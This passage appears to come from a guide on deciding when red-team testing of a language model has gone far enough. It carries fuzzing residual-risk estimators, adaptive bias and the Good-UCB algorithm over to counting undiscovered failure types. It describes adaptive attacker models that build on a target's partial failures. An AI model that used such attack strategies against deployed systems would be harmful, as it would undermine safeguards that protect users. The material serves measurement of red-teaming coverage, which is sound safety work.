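Even with independent inputs, the Good–Turing estimate can be badly wrong if one input produces several discoveries at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth test input enters a long, rarely used branch for the first time. The number of program parts seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

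In tests on eight real programs, the corrected estimate had about a fifth of the error of the plain Good–Turing estimate. On the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell below one in a thousand after about six minutes. A tester using the corrected estimate would have stopped after seven minutes, and one using the plain estimate after almost six hours. A red team faces a similar problem when one reply shows several types of failure, and it can likewise count replies instead of types.

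Adaptive search causes an error in the opposite, more dangerous direction. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and change it to create more inputs. The inputs are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, because each discovery changes what the fuzzer tries next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this error *adaptive bias*. The probability of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign, so estimates of the remaining risk that assume a fixed distribution are systematically too low. A tester who trusts them may stop even though reaching the permitted risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

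An attacker language model that learns from the target's replies can produce the same bias. Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts on average to find a partial failure, and another 1,000 to turn that into a complete one. An attempt from scratch has about a one in a million chance of producing a complete failure, but once the attacker has found the partial failure, each further attempt has a one in a thousand chance. A forecast based on the early attempts would miss this increase.

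Nobody seems to have a reliable correction. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers. One uses only the data since the last reset, and its estimates were too low by at least two orders of magnitude on all eight programs. The other two were too high, on average by factors of about 30 and 70. A cautious team would prefer an estimate that is too high, because it wastes queries but doesn't give false reassurance.

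Some testers don't estimate the remaining risk and simply stop when new discoveries become too infrequent. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a campaign reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to manage a budget, but it doesn't justify any claim about the bugs that remain.

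A red team can restore independence by treating each separate campaign as one draw, as it would for the zero-failure bound. If each campaign ends in one type of failure or in none, the Good–Turing estimate applies to the campaigns. The sample is then much smaller. With 1,000 campaigns of 1,000 queries each, there are 1,000 draws instead of a million, and the general error bound is 16 percentage points. The estimate is the chance that another campaign of the same length finds a new type of failure.

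### Choosing among several generators

A team can also adapt by switching between attackers, each of which makes independent attempts. Bubeck and colleagues studied this problem for power grids, where engineers have only minutes to find dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible ones. The engineers draw faults to simulate from several sources and try to find as many different dangerous ones as they can.

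The Good-UCB algorithm computes a Good–Turing estimate for each generator, adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the generator makes more attempts, and uses the generator with the highest total. Earlier results affect which generator is chosen, but the generators themselves do not learn, so each one's attempts are still independent draws from a fixed distribution. The estimate relies on this, so it fails for an attacker that learns.

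The proofs also assume that no two generators can find the same dangerous fault. Without that assumption, a discovery by one generator changes what remains for the others, and always choosing the generator most likely to find something new may not be the best strategy. The algorithm did well in experiments that violated the assumption. Two attacker models trained on similar text would probably find many of the same failures, which would also violate it.

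Bubeck and colleagues measure progress by how long it takes for every generator's probability of a new discovery to fall below a chosen level. A red team could stop at that point, but it would need enough attempts from each generator to know it had reached it. If the team divides a million queries equally among four generators in advance, the error bound on each generator's estimated probability is about 1.2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence for all four together. A fifth generator could still find a new type of failure on its first attempt, because the bounds cover only these four.
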